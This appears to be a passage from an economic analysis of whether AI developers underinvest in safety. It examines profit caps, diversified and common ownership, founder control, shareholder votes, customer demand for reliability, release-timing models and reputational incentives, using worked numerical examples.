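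Altman announced in May 2025 that OpenAI would drop the caps. He wrote in a letter published by OpenAI (2025) that they had made sense when one company might dominate, but not in "a world of many great AGI companies". Half of a $40 billion investment from SoftBank also depended on the restructuring and the end of the caps. OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. All of them now own ordinary stock with no cap on returns, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

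Altman plausibly argues that no single company is likely to make extreme profits if several share the market. But a cap also makes winning less valuable, which helps most when companies are racing rivals. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a related arrangement in which companies promise to donate much of any extremely large profit. Companies in the model often benefit from joining, especially when competition is more dangerous, and rarely want to withdraw when they learn each other's capabilities. This suggests that an industry-wide cap might have worked better than one that only OpenAI had to explain to investors.

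The restructuring also added to OpenAI's fixed obligations. The company agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft (Fortune, 2025), equal to about half of OpenAI's value at the time. Its shareholders could now gain without limit if it did very well, while more of the cost of a failure could fall on a supplier.

The Foundation kept a smaller stake in extreme success through a warrant, which gives it more shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, or grows by about 17 percent a year. If the price rises only eightfold, the warrant pays nothing, so on financial grounds alone the Foundation has some reason to want more extreme outcomes.

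Delaware's attorney general secured commitments that should keep such considerations out of safety decisions. OpenAI's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. A committee of the Foundation can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's risk limits, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). If directors follow these rules, removing the caps shouldn't affect whether OpenAI releases a dangerous model. Removing them could still affect safety indirectly. Directors can weigh investors' interests when they decide how much computing to buy or how quickly to expand, and those decisions determine how expensive a halt would be.

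### What a trillion-dollar company has to lose

Convex payoffs should matter less as a developer becomes more valuable. In banking economics, franchise value is the future profits that a bank would lose by failing. The greater a bank's franchise value, the more its shareholders have to lose from a reckless loan.

In the opening example, shareholders would reject the gamble if the safe plan were worth more than $540 billion. If the safe plan were worth $1 trillion, they would accept a gamble with the same odds only if success paid more than $3.8 trillion. They might still accept a gamble that made the company less valuable, but not one that reduced its value by more than the $200 billion the gamble would cost lenders. That is half the value of a $400 billion company but a fifth of the value of a $1 trillion company.

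The temptation seems to have weakened at Anthropic, whose shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the listing price. By the formula in the running example, if its compute contracts amounted to a further $300 billion of debt, shareholders would want to spend $4.8 billion on safety. Shareholders and suppliers together would want to spend $5.3 billion, so the contracts would reduce safety spending by only $0.5 billion. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic also raised $107.3 billion in November through the listing and a private share sale, which makes a default less likely.

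But this argument may work less well for AI developers than for banks. A bank can often protect its future profits by making safe loans, whereas an AI developer that doesn't improve its models may lose its customers to a rival with a better one. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it can use its AI to speed up its own research. At the listing price, investors were paying about 30 times the previous year's revenue, mostly for growth that hadn't happened yet. If a cautious developer would be worth only $500 billion, it can't protect a trillion dollars by being cautious, and the gamble in the opening example becomes attractive again.

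A developer's value can also fall quickly while its contracts stay the same. Investors' estimates of Anthropic's value dropped in October 2026, then moved to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion after shares fell in November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Jensen and Meckling noted that computer makers in financial trouble could lose customers who relied on their future support, and AI customers may be just as quick to leave.

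Borrowing reduces safety spending most at companies of middling value that owe a lot. In the running example, a developer worth $100 billion or less would spend nothing on safety even without debt, so borrowing can't reduce its spending. A developer worth $400 billion would spend $2.8 billion if it had no debt and nothing if it owed $300 billion. Anthropic's shareholders would want to spend nothing on safety only if its shares lost about nine tenths of their listing value while the company still owed $300 billion.

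## The investor account: owners who hold the whole market

Shareholders willing to gamble with one company's money may still care about damage to their other investments. Most large investors own shares in hundreds of companies. If one company profits by harming the others, its shareholders can lose more on their other shares than they gain from that company. They then want the company to spend more on safety than is best for the company itself.

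Hansen and Lott (1996), in *Externalities and Corporate Objectives in a World with Diversified Shareholder/Consumers*, argue that shareholders with diversified portfolios want each company to maximize the value of the whole portfolio rather than its own value, so it should take account of its effects on other companies. Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, applies this to climate change. She imagines BlackRock, the asset manager, deciding whether to make Chevron and Exxon cut their emissions by 40 percent. If the cuts lowered both share prices by 20 percent, BlackRock would lose $6.3 billion. But its portfolio would avoid an estimated $9.7 billion of climate damage, based on a standard climate model, for a net gain of $3.4 billion.

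Investors of this kind own much of the stock market. Asset managers hold 65 percent of listed shares in the United States and 59 percent in the United Kingdom, according to the OECD's *How are institutional investors shaping capital markets and why does it matter?* (2026). *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that the funds with large stakes in frontier AI also own shares in nearly every large company, and that those companies now use AI for decisions about credit, hiring and medical diagnosis.

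In the running example, suppose the $20 trillion catastrophe would destroy the developer's own $1 trillion, cost other listed companies $5 trillion and do $14 trillion of other harm. An investor who owned the same fraction of every company would count a loss of $6 trillion. That investor would want the developer to spend 2 ln(0.02 × 6,000 / 2), or $8.2 billion, on safety. The developer's own optimum is $4.6 billion and society's is $10.6 billion. Raising spending from $4.6 billion to $8.2 billion would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.03 percent and remove more than 90 percent of the avoidable cost to society.

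### What a portfolio leaves out

The other $14 trillion falls on people as workers, customers, homeowners and owners of small businesses, or on public property. Even a perfectly diversified investor ignores these losses. Magill, Quinzii and Rochet (2023) show in *A Theory of the Stakeholder Corporation* that companies invest too little in preventing risks to their workers and customers because shareholders don't bear those losses. They suggest instructing companies to maximize the total welfare of everyone with a stake in them, including workers and customers.

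Deaths affect a portfolio only through lost profits, and the death of a retired person costs most companies very little. If the catastrophe killed many people but cost other listed companies only $1 trillion, the diversified investor would want $6.0 billion of safety spending. The social optimum would still be $10.6 billion.

A diversified investor may also want to prevent things that don't harm society. On *The Responsibility of Investing*, a podcast from the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment, Chris Jurgens of Omidyar Network described how a new capability from Anthropic or OpenAI could move the share prices of a whole category of software companies. When those prices fall because customers have found a better product, the investors' loss is partly the customers' gain. Hansen and Lott's argument applies to losses from competition as well as to physical damage, so an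 investor could want to slow an AI developer for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Owners of several rivals

Common ownership, where the same investors hold stakes in competing companies, could also make a race less intense. In the earlier contest for a $600 billion prize, a developer that skipped a month of testing gained $40 billion and its two rivals lost $20 billion each. An investor with 5 percent of all three would gain $2 billion and lose $2 billion, so it would have no reason to want the month skipped. An investor with 10 percent of the first developer and 5 percent of each rival would gain $4 billion and lose $2 billion, for a net gain of $2 billion.

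In the running example, the race doubled the full cost of a dollar of safety spending and reduced the developer's optimum to $3.2 billion. An investor with equal stakes in all three developers would ignore that extra cost, because the delay from safety work only moves money between its own holdings. If it owned nothing else, it would want the developer to spend $4.6 billion on safety, or $6.8 billion if a catastrophe at one developer would destroy all three.

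Technology companies that own parts of AI developers have a weaker version of this incentive. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and at least 9 percent of Anthropic. If DeepMind skipped the month of testing, Alphabet would gain $40 billion and lose only $1.8 billion on its Anthropic shares. Amazon has a similar stake in Anthropic, and Microsoft has about 27 percent of OpenAI.

These owners also sell computing to the developers. Nvidia, which announced plans in 2025 to invest in both OpenAI and Anthropic, has little reason to care which of them wins, but it sells more chips when both are rushing. The same is true of the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Owning shares in several developers may therefore do little to make a supplier want a slower race.

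Common ownership could reduce racing, but it could also hurt customers by raising prices. The theory's first premise, as described in the Cato Institute's sceptical *Calm Down about Common Ownership*, is that investors who own several rivals want the whole industry's profits to be as high as possible, so they would prefer that its companies not take business from each other.

In theory, developers could slow research without raising prices. In Gan's model, a common limit on research would leave more computing power to serve customers with existing AI systems, though better systems would arrive later. Gan therefore distinguishes limits on research from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim to show that an exemption from competition law would be harmless.

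Economists also disagree about whether common ownership changes what managers do. Condon cites several studies in which companies that shared more owners with their competitors were less likely to pay executives for outperforming those competitors. Gilje, Gormley and Levit (2018), in *Who's Paying Attention?*, developed a measure that allows for investors who don't notice how one company affects the rest of their portfolio. They found that the overlap in ownership had grown far more than managers' incentive to consider how their decisions affect other companies. Shared ownership is therefore poor evidence that anyone is restraining the race between AI developers.

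Condon notes that large investors advertise their power to make companies cut emissions but deny having any influence over how companies compete. If index funds can make AI developers more careful, they might also be able to make AI more expensive.

### Founders with most of their wealth in one company

Even when diversified investors want more safety, they may not have the votes to get it. Many large technology companies have a controlling shareholder, often a founder whose shares carry extra votes under a dual-class structure. *Controlling Externalities* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2023) estimated how much of controlling shareholders' wealth was in the company they controlled. Across 25 large technology companies, the figure ranged from about 50 to nearly 100 percent, and it was over 90 percent at Amazon and Facebook.

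Dharmapala and Khanna point out that dual-class shares could in principle help. A founder could sell most of her shares, invest the money across the whole market and still control the company, which would give her both the power and a financial reason to prevent harm to other companies. But founders mostly keep their shares. They may be too optimistic about their companies or want to put off paying capital gains tax, and other shareholders may want them to keep a large stake so that they continue to work hard.

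A founder would also have to diversify almost completely before it made much difference. An owner with a fraction a of the developer and a fraction b of every other listed company pays a of each dollar of safety spending. In a catastrophe, that owner loses a of the developer's $1 trillion and b of the other companies' $5 trillion. In billions, the loss that counts is therefore

L = 1,000 + 5,000 × b / a

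The table assumes that other listed companies are worth $100 trillion in total and that founders invest the rest of their wealth evenly across them.

| Owner | Loss counted ($ billion) | Safety spending wanted ($ billion) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder with 90% of wealth in the developer | 1,006 | 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Founder with 50% | 1,050 | 4.7 | 0.19% |
| Founder with 10% | 1,450 | 5.3 | 0.14% |
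| Investor with the same share of every company | 6,000 | 8.2 | 0.03% |
| Investor whose share of other companies is five times its share of the developer | 26,000 | 11.1 | 0.008% |

A founder who had moved 90 percent of her wealth out of the developer would want only $0.7 billion more safety spending than one who had moved none. The last investor in the table wants more safety spending than is socially optimal, because other shareholders would pay for most of it. This is a reason not to let investors with tiny stakes set the safety budget, though they have little power to do so.

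Diversified shareholders have little help from the law. In 2022 a Meta shareholder, James McRitchie, sued the company's directors for ignoring how its decisions harmed its shareholders' other investments. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2024, holding that directors owe duties to shareholders as investors in that company. Anthropic's directors have more freedom because the company is a public benefit corporation, but its founders hold enough votes to limit what outside shareholders can demand.

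Index funds can't vote at OpenAI while it remains private. Investors in private developers can set conditions before they provide money, which *Who Can Say No?* compares to Parliament's power to refuse funds to the government. This could give investors real influence over a company that keeps raising capital, as Anthropic did in 2026. But one investor's refusal achieves little if others are waiting to buy the same shares, and a fund that can't buy the shares can't set conditions.

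### Shareholder votes on AI

Meta's annual meeting in May 2026 shows how little AI proposals can achieve when a founder has most of the votes. According to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the best-supported AI proposal, which asked for a report on oversight of how Meta uses data for AI, received 10.2 percent of the votes cast for or against. A proposal about data protection in chatbots received 6.6 percent. UAO Research (2026) reported about 27 percent for the best-supported AI proposal, but the Form 8-K shows that this was the result for a proposal to hold a yearly vote on executive pay.

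Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61 percent of Meta's votes. *Meta AGM Results*, a newsletter's recount, estimates that without them, support would have been 32.9 percent for the proposed report on AI data and 21.3 percent for the chatbot proposal. A proposal on Meta's dual-class shares would have passed with 85.2 percent. His control therefore explains why the share-class proposal failed, but the other shareholders would have rejected both AI proposals anyway.

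Support at other companies has varied widely. IBM has no controlling founder, yet a proposal about bias in AI received only 2.4 percent of the vote there in April 2026, according to UAO Research. An earlier proposal for more transparency about AI at Apple received 37.5 percent, as Sustainable Investor reported. Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) counts 18 AI proposals that were voted on in 2025. Eight received more than 20 percent of independent shareholders' votes, including five that received more than 30 percent.

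These votes are weak evidence of how investors would respond to a proposal on catastrophic risk. The proposals at Meta, IBM and Apple concerned data, bias and transparency, and an investor worried about a catastrophe could reasonably think that another company report would do nothing to prevent one. Large investors can also press their case in private. BlackRock has argued that closed meetings can achieve more than votes against management. When shareholders withdraw a proposal before a vote, Condon takes it as a sign that the company has given them what they wanted. But outsiders can't easily check what investors ask for in private.

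### Why fund managers do so little

Fund managers bear the cost of influencing companies but receive very little of the benefit. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst make this argument about index funds in a paper that UAO Research summarizes. In the running example, raising safety spending from $4.6 billion to $8.2 billion would make diversified investors $6.4 billion better off on average. If a manager whose clients owned a tenth of every company brought about this increase, those clients would gain $640 million. At an annual fee of 0.05 percent of assets, the manager would earn an extra $320,000 a year, perhaps enough to employ one or two people. The clients of competing managers would get the rest without paying for it.

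An asset manager may also have clients with opposing interests. Condon notes that managers usually vote all their funds' shares the same way, even though a fund concentrated in the industry causing the harm would lose from stricter policies. A manager that runs both a technology fund and a market-wide index fund would face this conflict over AI, but a pension fund that pays all its members from one pool would not.

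Many investors also lack expertise. On the PRI podcast, Jurgens cited a survey in which only 14 percent of venture capital investors rated their ability to assess AI risk as good, while about 75 percent thought they were fairly strong on environmental, social and governance issues in general. Those figures are for venture investors, not index fund managers, but Jurgens described a similar gap between interest and capacity across the wider market.

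The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026) drew on six roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries, along with 60 interviews. Most participants worked on stewardship, which includes voting and talking to companies on behalf of a fund's clients. They discussed what investors could try to achieve and what help they would need. These questions were still open in April 2026, which suggests that investors had no agreed plan for influencing AI developers.

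Owners who hold the whole market have started to say what they expect on AI governance. Sodali's *Investor expectations and company disclosures on governance of AI* found that 26 of the 65 large investment managers it reviewed had published explicit expectations, and another 15 described talking to companies about AI. The expectations include directors with relevant skills and a formal AI policy approved by the board. A developer could meet both without spending much more on safety.

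### When slowing AI hurts the whole portfolio

Diversified investors now have a lot of money in AI. Dharmapala and Khanna note that Facebook, Amazon, Netflix, Google, Microsoft and Apple made up about a quarter of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in mid-2021. Most of the six have since invested heavily in AI. A policy that slowed the whole industry could therefore cost an index fund a lot of money, even if the fund's returns didn't depend on which company won.

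Suppose investors held $20 trillion of shares in AI developers and their suppliers, and a three-month pause by all developers would lower the value of those shares by 2 percent, or $400 billion. For investors with $6 trillion to lose in a catastrophe, the pause would be worthwhile only if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by almost 7 percentage points. In the running example, that probability is only 2 percent even with no safety spending. By contrast, the extra $3.6 billion of safety spending these investors want would reduce their expected losses by $10 billion.

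Investors could therefore sincerely support larger safety budgets while opposing a pause. An investor who put the initial risk at 10 percent might support both if a pause would remove most of that risk.

### What climate campaigns suggest

Investors have pressed oil companies much harder than AI developers. By 2019, 360 investors with $34 trillion in assets had joined Climate Action 100+, which asks companies to set long-term targets for cutting emissions. Investors have also proposed that fossil fuel companies and utilities examine how they would fare if the world limited warming to two degrees. In 2017, these proposals received 41 percent support on average, and three passed. The next year, investors withdrew 12 of 20 such proposals because boards had agreed to act.

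Condon considers this evidence that investors were protecting their portfolios. She argues that if the demands had been good for the oil companies themselves, shareholders with concentrated stakes should have supported them too, but they gave less support than institutions did. That fits her theory, although institutions may also have been responding to clients who cared about the climate for its own sake. If so, the campaigns are weaker evidence of what a purely financial investor would do about AI.

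Disclosure and targets matter only if emissions fall by more than regulation and market prices would have caused anyway. Condon cites *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World*, by José Azar and colleagues, which found that companies in which BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street held larger stakes tended to have lower emissions afterwards. This is encouraging, but the three firms may have held larger stakes in companies that were going to cut emissions regardless.

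Investors would find AI developers harder to influence than Chevron and Exxon. They can measure an oil company's emissions in tonnes, but they have no comparable measure of how much a safety budget has reduced the risk of catastrophe. Chevron and Exxon also have no founder with a majority of the votes who could outvote other shareholders.

Competitors could also undo the benefit. Condon acknowledges that her BlackRock example leaves out much of how supply and demand would respond. If other producers replaced more than about 35 percent of the emissions that Chevron and Exxon cut, the avoided damage would be less than the $6.3 billion BlackRock lost, unless BlackRock made up the difference through gains on its shares in those producers. An index fund that persuaded Alphabet to slow down could have the same problem, because some of Alphabet's customers would move to OpenAI, in which the fund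 has no vote and only an indirect stake through companies such as Microsoft.

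## The case that the gap is small or runs the other way

Customers who would switch to a faster developer may also switch to a more reliable one. If unsafe models lose sales, a developer that cares only about profit will still pay for safety. In some cases it may even be more careful than is best for society.

### When customers pay for safety

Tsoy models how customers' demands could lead an AI provider to reduce everyday errors. In the model, competing travel agencies all use one provider's language model, and an agency loses reputation or pays a penalty if its chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation. The provider first decides how much safety training to do and negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies then decide how much training to add, and finally compete for travelers.

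Each agency's cost per sale is

a + b / N^β

where N is the amount of safety training behind its chatbot, counting both the provider's and its own. The cost of accidents that training could prevent is b, β measures how quickly training prevents them, and a covers all other costs.

An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it sells more, partly by taking customers from other agencies. It counts those customers as a gain, although the industry as a whole gains nothing when they switch. In the race account, the wish to take customers from rivals makes companies cut safety, but here it makes them spend more. If m is the number of agencies and γ measures how similar their products are, from 0 to 1, a cost reduction is worth more to the agency that makes it than to the industry by a factor of

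(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

For five agencies that sell very similar trips (γ = 0.8), the factor is 3.7. If β is 1, safety training rises with the square root of this factor, so the agencies' chatbots get 1.9 times as much training as would maximize the industry's profit.

Industry profit is a low standard, so Tsoy also uses a benchmark that includes customers' gains from buying more at lower prices. The five agencies still do 9 percent more training than this benchmark requires, but if their products are less alike (γ = 0.3), they do 10 percent less. Competition leads to more than enough training by this measure only if it is strong, which in the model means γ²(m − 1) + γ exceeds 2.

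Even the second benchmark leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers, which Tsoy adds in an extension. If training could prevent all of that harm, the five very similar agencies would train too little whenever their customers' uncompensated losses exceeded about 22 percent of what the same accidents cost the agencies. If the losses equaled those costs, the agencies would do 20 percent too little training. Even ordinary harm could therefore reverse Tsoy's favorable result.

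The provider, which corresponds to an AI developer, has a weaker incentive to improve safety than the agencies do. In the main version of the model, accidents don't hurt its reputation, and it gains from safety only through higher fees. Suppose it gets half of what safety is worth to the agencies, and the benefit of training grows with the square root of the amount of training. It will do a quarter of the training that would maximize the industry's profit, or about an eighth if it charges by the token (a unit of text) and the agencies are very similar.

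When the agencies also do some training of their own, their chatbots end up just as safe, but five companies pay separately to fix what the provider could have fixed once. The agencies' training can fix a travel chatbot that gives legal advice, but it can't stop someone from buying access to the same model to plan a cyberattack.

Tsoy expects more competition between providers to lower fees without changing how much anyone invests in safety. Moving some of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider wouldn't increase investment either, because the provider would pass the cost on through its fees. But additional liability would increase investment if training could prevent most of the accidents.

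Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors that become predictably rarer with more training data. An agency can learn from thousands of conversations how often its chatbot makes such errors, but not how likely a catastrophe is, and it would bear only a tiny part of the loss from one. Tsoy's model is good evidence that customers will pay for reliability, but it gives no reason to expect them to pay for most of the $10.6 billion of safety spending that would be socially optimal in the running example.

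### Benefits that developers do not capture

A developer that ignores harm to outsiders may also ignore benefits to them. If its customers would have paid far more than its price, they lose more than the developer does when it delays a model, so the developer could wait too long.

Choi and colleagues work out when the harm and the benefit that a developer ignores cancel out. In their model, a single developer has a new system that is unsafe with probability λ. The developer can release the system now, or test it for one period and release it only if the test finds nothing wrong. The test detects an unsafe system with probability β. A safe system earns the developer a profit of 1 per period and gives customers a further benefit of C. An unsafe system does D of harm to society, and the developer pays L of that and then withdraws the system.

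If both periods count equally, the developer's expected profits are

Release now: 2(1 − λ) − λL

Test first: (1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L

Testing gives up one period of profit but avoids the liability whenever the test detects a problem. The developer therefore prefers to release now if

1 − λ > λβL

Society counts customers' benefits and the whole harm, so it prefers an immediate release if

(1 + C)(1 − λ) > λβD

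Dividing both sides by 1 + C turns this into the developer's condition, with D / (1 + C) in place of L. The two agree if L = D / (1 + C), which is the same as

(D − L) / L = C / 1

The left side is the harm the developer doesn't pay for, divided by the harm it does pay for. The right side is customers' benefit divided by the developer's profit. The developer is too willing to release if the left side is larger, and too cautious if it is smaller. Choi and colleagues show that this holds however the developer weighs the two periods, and that it also applies to whether to release the system at all.

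Lucking and colleagues estimate that research returns about four times as much to society as to the company that pays for it. If AI models are similar, C is about 3, though this is only a rough guide because their ratio counts benefits to other companies rather than to customers. Suppose the developer earns $1 billion per period, its customers gain another $3 billion, the test detects 80 percent of unsafe systems, and the developer would pay $10 billion after a failure.

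| Total harm if the system is unsafe ($ billion) | Developer releases now if the risk is below | Society prefers release now if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11% | 20% |
| 40 | 11% | 11% |
| 200 | 11% | 2.4% |

If an unsafe system would cause $20 billion of harm and there is a 15 percent chance that the system is unsafe, the developer tests first. Testing raises its expected profit by $0.35 billion compared with immediate release, but leaves society $1 billion worse off because customers have to wait. If the harm would be $200 billion and the risk is 5 percent, the developer releases the system immediately. It gains $0.55 billion by skipping the test, and society loses $4.2 billion.

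So the sceptics are right that a developer can be too cautious even if it pays for only half of the harm it causes. But a catastrophe is different, because in the running example the developer would lose only $1 trillion of the $20 trillion in harm. Its customers' benefit would have to be 19 times its profit to balance the harm it ignores. If the benefit were only three times its profit, the right liability would be $5 trillion, which the developer couldn't pay.

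Choi and colleagues also assume that a developer can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further damage, so an early release has the advantage of revealing whether the system is safe. This assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not for a system that causes a catastrophe, because withdrawing it afterwards may achieve nothing.

Their model is about when to release a system, and they explicitly leave out how much a developer invests in making it safe. That omission matters because customers lose nothing from safety work that doesn't delay a release. Better security or more monitoring costs only money, so the benefits the developer doesn't capture are no reason to cut back on it. Those benefits actually favor more safety work if a catastrophe would also deprive customers of the product.

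Some safety work does cause delay. Suppose each dollar of safety spending in the running example also cost customers $3 in delay. The social optimum would fall from $10.6 billion to 2 ln(0.02 × 20,000 / 8), or $7.8 billion, still well above the developer's optimum of $4.6 billion. The gap would disappear only if each dollar of safety spending cost customers $19. A cost that high seems unlikely when several developers offer similar models, because customers can use a rival's model while they wait. It is more plausible when a rule delays the whole industry.

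### Two companies that race or wait for each other

With two companies, Choi and colleagues find that competition can cause either a race to the bottom or the opposite problem, in which each company waits to see how the other's release goes. In their model, each company can release its system early or test it for a period first. If one releases a safe system first, it keeps more than half of the market after the other arrives. The companies use similar methods, so if one system is unsafe, the other probably is too.

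In an extreme case, the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe. As before, a safe system earns a total of $1 billion per period, and an unsafe one costs its developer $10 billion. Two companies that release at the same time share profits and losses equally, while one that releases first keeps 65 percent of the market. The table shows each company's expected earnings in two situations. In the first, the risk is 10 percent and tests are perfect. In the second, the risk is 13 percent and a test misses a quarter of unsafe systems.

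| A company's expected profit ($ billion) | 10% risk, perfect tests | 13% risk, tests detect 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies wait | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| It releases early, its rival waits | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| It waits, its rival releases early | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Both release early | 0.40 | 0.22 |

With perfect tests, each company does better by releasing early, whatever its rival does, but when both release early, both end up with less than if they had waited. If the first to release kept only 60 percent of the market, releasing early would benefit a company only if it expected its rival to do the same. Both could then wait, or both could release early out of what Choi and colleagues call "fear of missing out".

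In the second situation, both companies would gain from releasing early, because they would learn things from the market that they can't learn from their tests. But each would rather let the other take the risk, since the other's failure would reveal that its own system is unsafe too. So neither releases early, and each earns $0.15 billion instead of $0.22 billion.

Companies are more likely to race when the first to release gains a large advantage. For a given advantage, as the risk rises, they go from racing to waiting too much. When the risk is very high, both companies wait, and this is best for their joint profit. Having similar technology can worsen either problem. When being first matters a lot, similarity makes an early lead worth more, because both systems are more likely to be safe and compete later. When it matters less, similarity makes waiting more attractive, because a company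 can learn more from its rival's release. Companies may also wait if their technologies are unrelated, since a rival that fails will leave them the whole market.

Both outcomes reduce the companies' joint profit, but they may not be bad for society. If customers' benefit is three times the companies' profit and an unsafe release does $20 billion of total harm, the race in the first column leaves society $1.6 billion better off than if both companies waited, because customers get the product sooner. The race is bad for society only if the total harm is more than $36 billion. In the second column, waiting is bad for society only if the total harm is less than about $48 billion.

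Both results support caution for larger harms. Choi and colleagues find that when the harm is large enough and the two periods count about equally, society does best if neither company releases early, so waiting for a rival is a good outcome rather than a market failure. In the race account, companies may go too fast even for their own good. Society therefore has reason to worry about companies moving too slowly on ordinary products, but not on systems that could cause a catastrophe.

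### Reputation, staff and the fear of regulation

A company's reputation can suffer even when no court makes it pay. In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that share prices fell. Inaccurate services caused the largest falls, followed by unsafe ones, breaches of privacy and unfair treatment. The falls were larger for small companies and for more recent failures.

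This order suggests that investors care most about faults that customers notice in daily use, which supports Tsoy's view that reliability pays. It is less reassuring about the leading AI developers, because they are very large and their most dangerous faults may never trouble an ordinary customer.

Investors may also punish carelessness before anything goes wrong. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, examined American share prices after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. They used pre-release environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings to measure how well companies managed social risks. Over about two weeks, the shares of poorly rated companies did 4 percentage points worse than those of highly rated ones, after allowing for how much each stood to gain from AI. The difference was larger among companies with more exposure to AI, and ratings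 for privacy and data security mattered most.

Analysts didn't revise their earnings forecasts differently for the two groups, but options that insure against a large fall in the share price became relatively more expensive for companies with poor social ratings. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors saw a greater risk of rare, severe losses. Shares in poorly rated companies also underperformed when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, which raised concerns about AI safety without revealing anything new about AI's capabilities.

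For the developer in the running example, 4 percent of its value is $40 billion, almost four times the socially optimal safety budget. If investors would cut its value by that much for neglecting safety, it would hardly need another incentive. This is probably the best evidence for the sceptics, but applying it to AI developers is a big step. Ceccarelli and Wang excluded technology companies because they wanted to study businesses that use AI rather than build it. Ratings also reflect what outsiders can see, so a developer could earn a good one for its privacy policies without testing whether its models can help build weapons.

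From January 2023 to December 2024, investors who bought the poorly rated companies with high exposure to AI and bet against the highly rated ones would have gained about 55 percent. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret this gain as a reward for accepting more risk, which would mean that careless companies pay more to raise money. The gain could also mean that investors were too worried at first.

Evidence from computer security is less favorable to the sceptics. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a preprint, examines share prices after incidents from 2012 to 2022. Simpler methods give an estimated median loss of $123 million in market value per incident. But share prices become more volatile around incidents, and companies' prices move together, which makes chance movements look meaningful. After correcting for both, the study finds no statistically significant effect across the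 market. Some companies may still have lost a lot, but investors don't seem to punish security failures reliably.

None of these studies shows how a serious failure would affect a leading developer today. The failures that Song and colleagues studied all happened before 2025. OpenAI has no public share price, and Anthropic has had one only since November 2026. Sales growth after a failure wouldn't prove that customers didn't care, because demand for AI is growing so fast that sales might have risen even more without the failure.

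Damage to its reputation also can't make a developer lose more than everything it has. The running example already assumes that a catastrophe would destroy the developer's whole $1 trillion, including its reputation, yet the developer's privately optimal safety spending is only $4.6 billion.

Reputation gives a developer a stronger incentive to spend on safety if customers treat smaller failures as warnings of larger ones. Suppose near misses were ten times as likely as a catastrophe, each cost the developer $100 billion in lost business, and safety spending reduced both risks in the same proportion. The developer would then act as if a catastrophe cost it $2 trillion and would spend $6.0 billion on safety. Its spending would reach the social optimum only if each near miss cost it $1.9 trillion, which is more than the developer is worth. Like Weil's proposal to make developers pay damages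 for near misses, this helps only if dangerous systems give some warning.

Staff can notice problems that customers and investors can't, and a developer that neglects safety may lose them, as OpenAI lost Anthropic's founders. That risk gives a developer some reason to listen to them. But safety researcher Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic in February 2026 suggests that this may not be enough, even at a company known for its commitment to safety. In his resignation letter, which Choi and colleagues quote, he wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

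Fear of regulation gives developers another reason to be careful, because a serious accident could lead to strict new laws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is little evidence on how well these work in the long run. But a developer still counts only its own losses. If an accident led to laws that cost each of three developers $100 billion, the responsible one would ignore the $200 billion its rivals lost. The threat of regulation is also weaker if politicians promise not to regulate, and it can encourage measures that look good rather than ones that reduce risk.

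### Whether safety rules protect incumbents and delay benefits

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is among the best-known opponents of rules that would slow AI down. His 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* compares supporters of AI regulation to the "Baptists" and "bootleggers" who supported Prohibition. The Baptists sincerely believed alcohol was harmful, while the bootleggers made money by selling it illegally. Andreessen thinks some heads of AI companies are bootleggers, who would profit if regulation protected them from startups and open-source software. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, also from 2023, argues that slowing AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

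His firm invests in startups that such rules might hurt, which gives him an interest in the outcome too but doesn't make him wrong. Suppose a rule cost every developer $1 billion a year. That would be about 1.5 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but all the revenue of a startup that earned $1 billion. Customers would then have fewer companies to choose from and would probably pay more. If the rule was meant to prevent ordinary errors, which customers and courts can already punish, the loss of competition could easily do more harm than the errors.

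Exempting small companies would avoid much of this cost. But a small company that could cause a catastrophe shouldn't be exempt, because it has little to lose. A rule that such a company can't afford may protect larger competitors and still make society safer, as Texas's insurance requirement for oil drillers seems to have done.

Choi and colleagues partly agree with Andreessen about openness. They suggest that governments support open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because these give customers an alternative to the market leader and so reduce the advantage of being first. But they assume that a developer can withdraw an unsafe system, which isn't possible once others have downloaded the model. Their suggestion therefore makes more sense for models that could do only limited harm. Choi and colleagues favor direct regulation based on risk when policymakers can do little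 about the advantage of being first.

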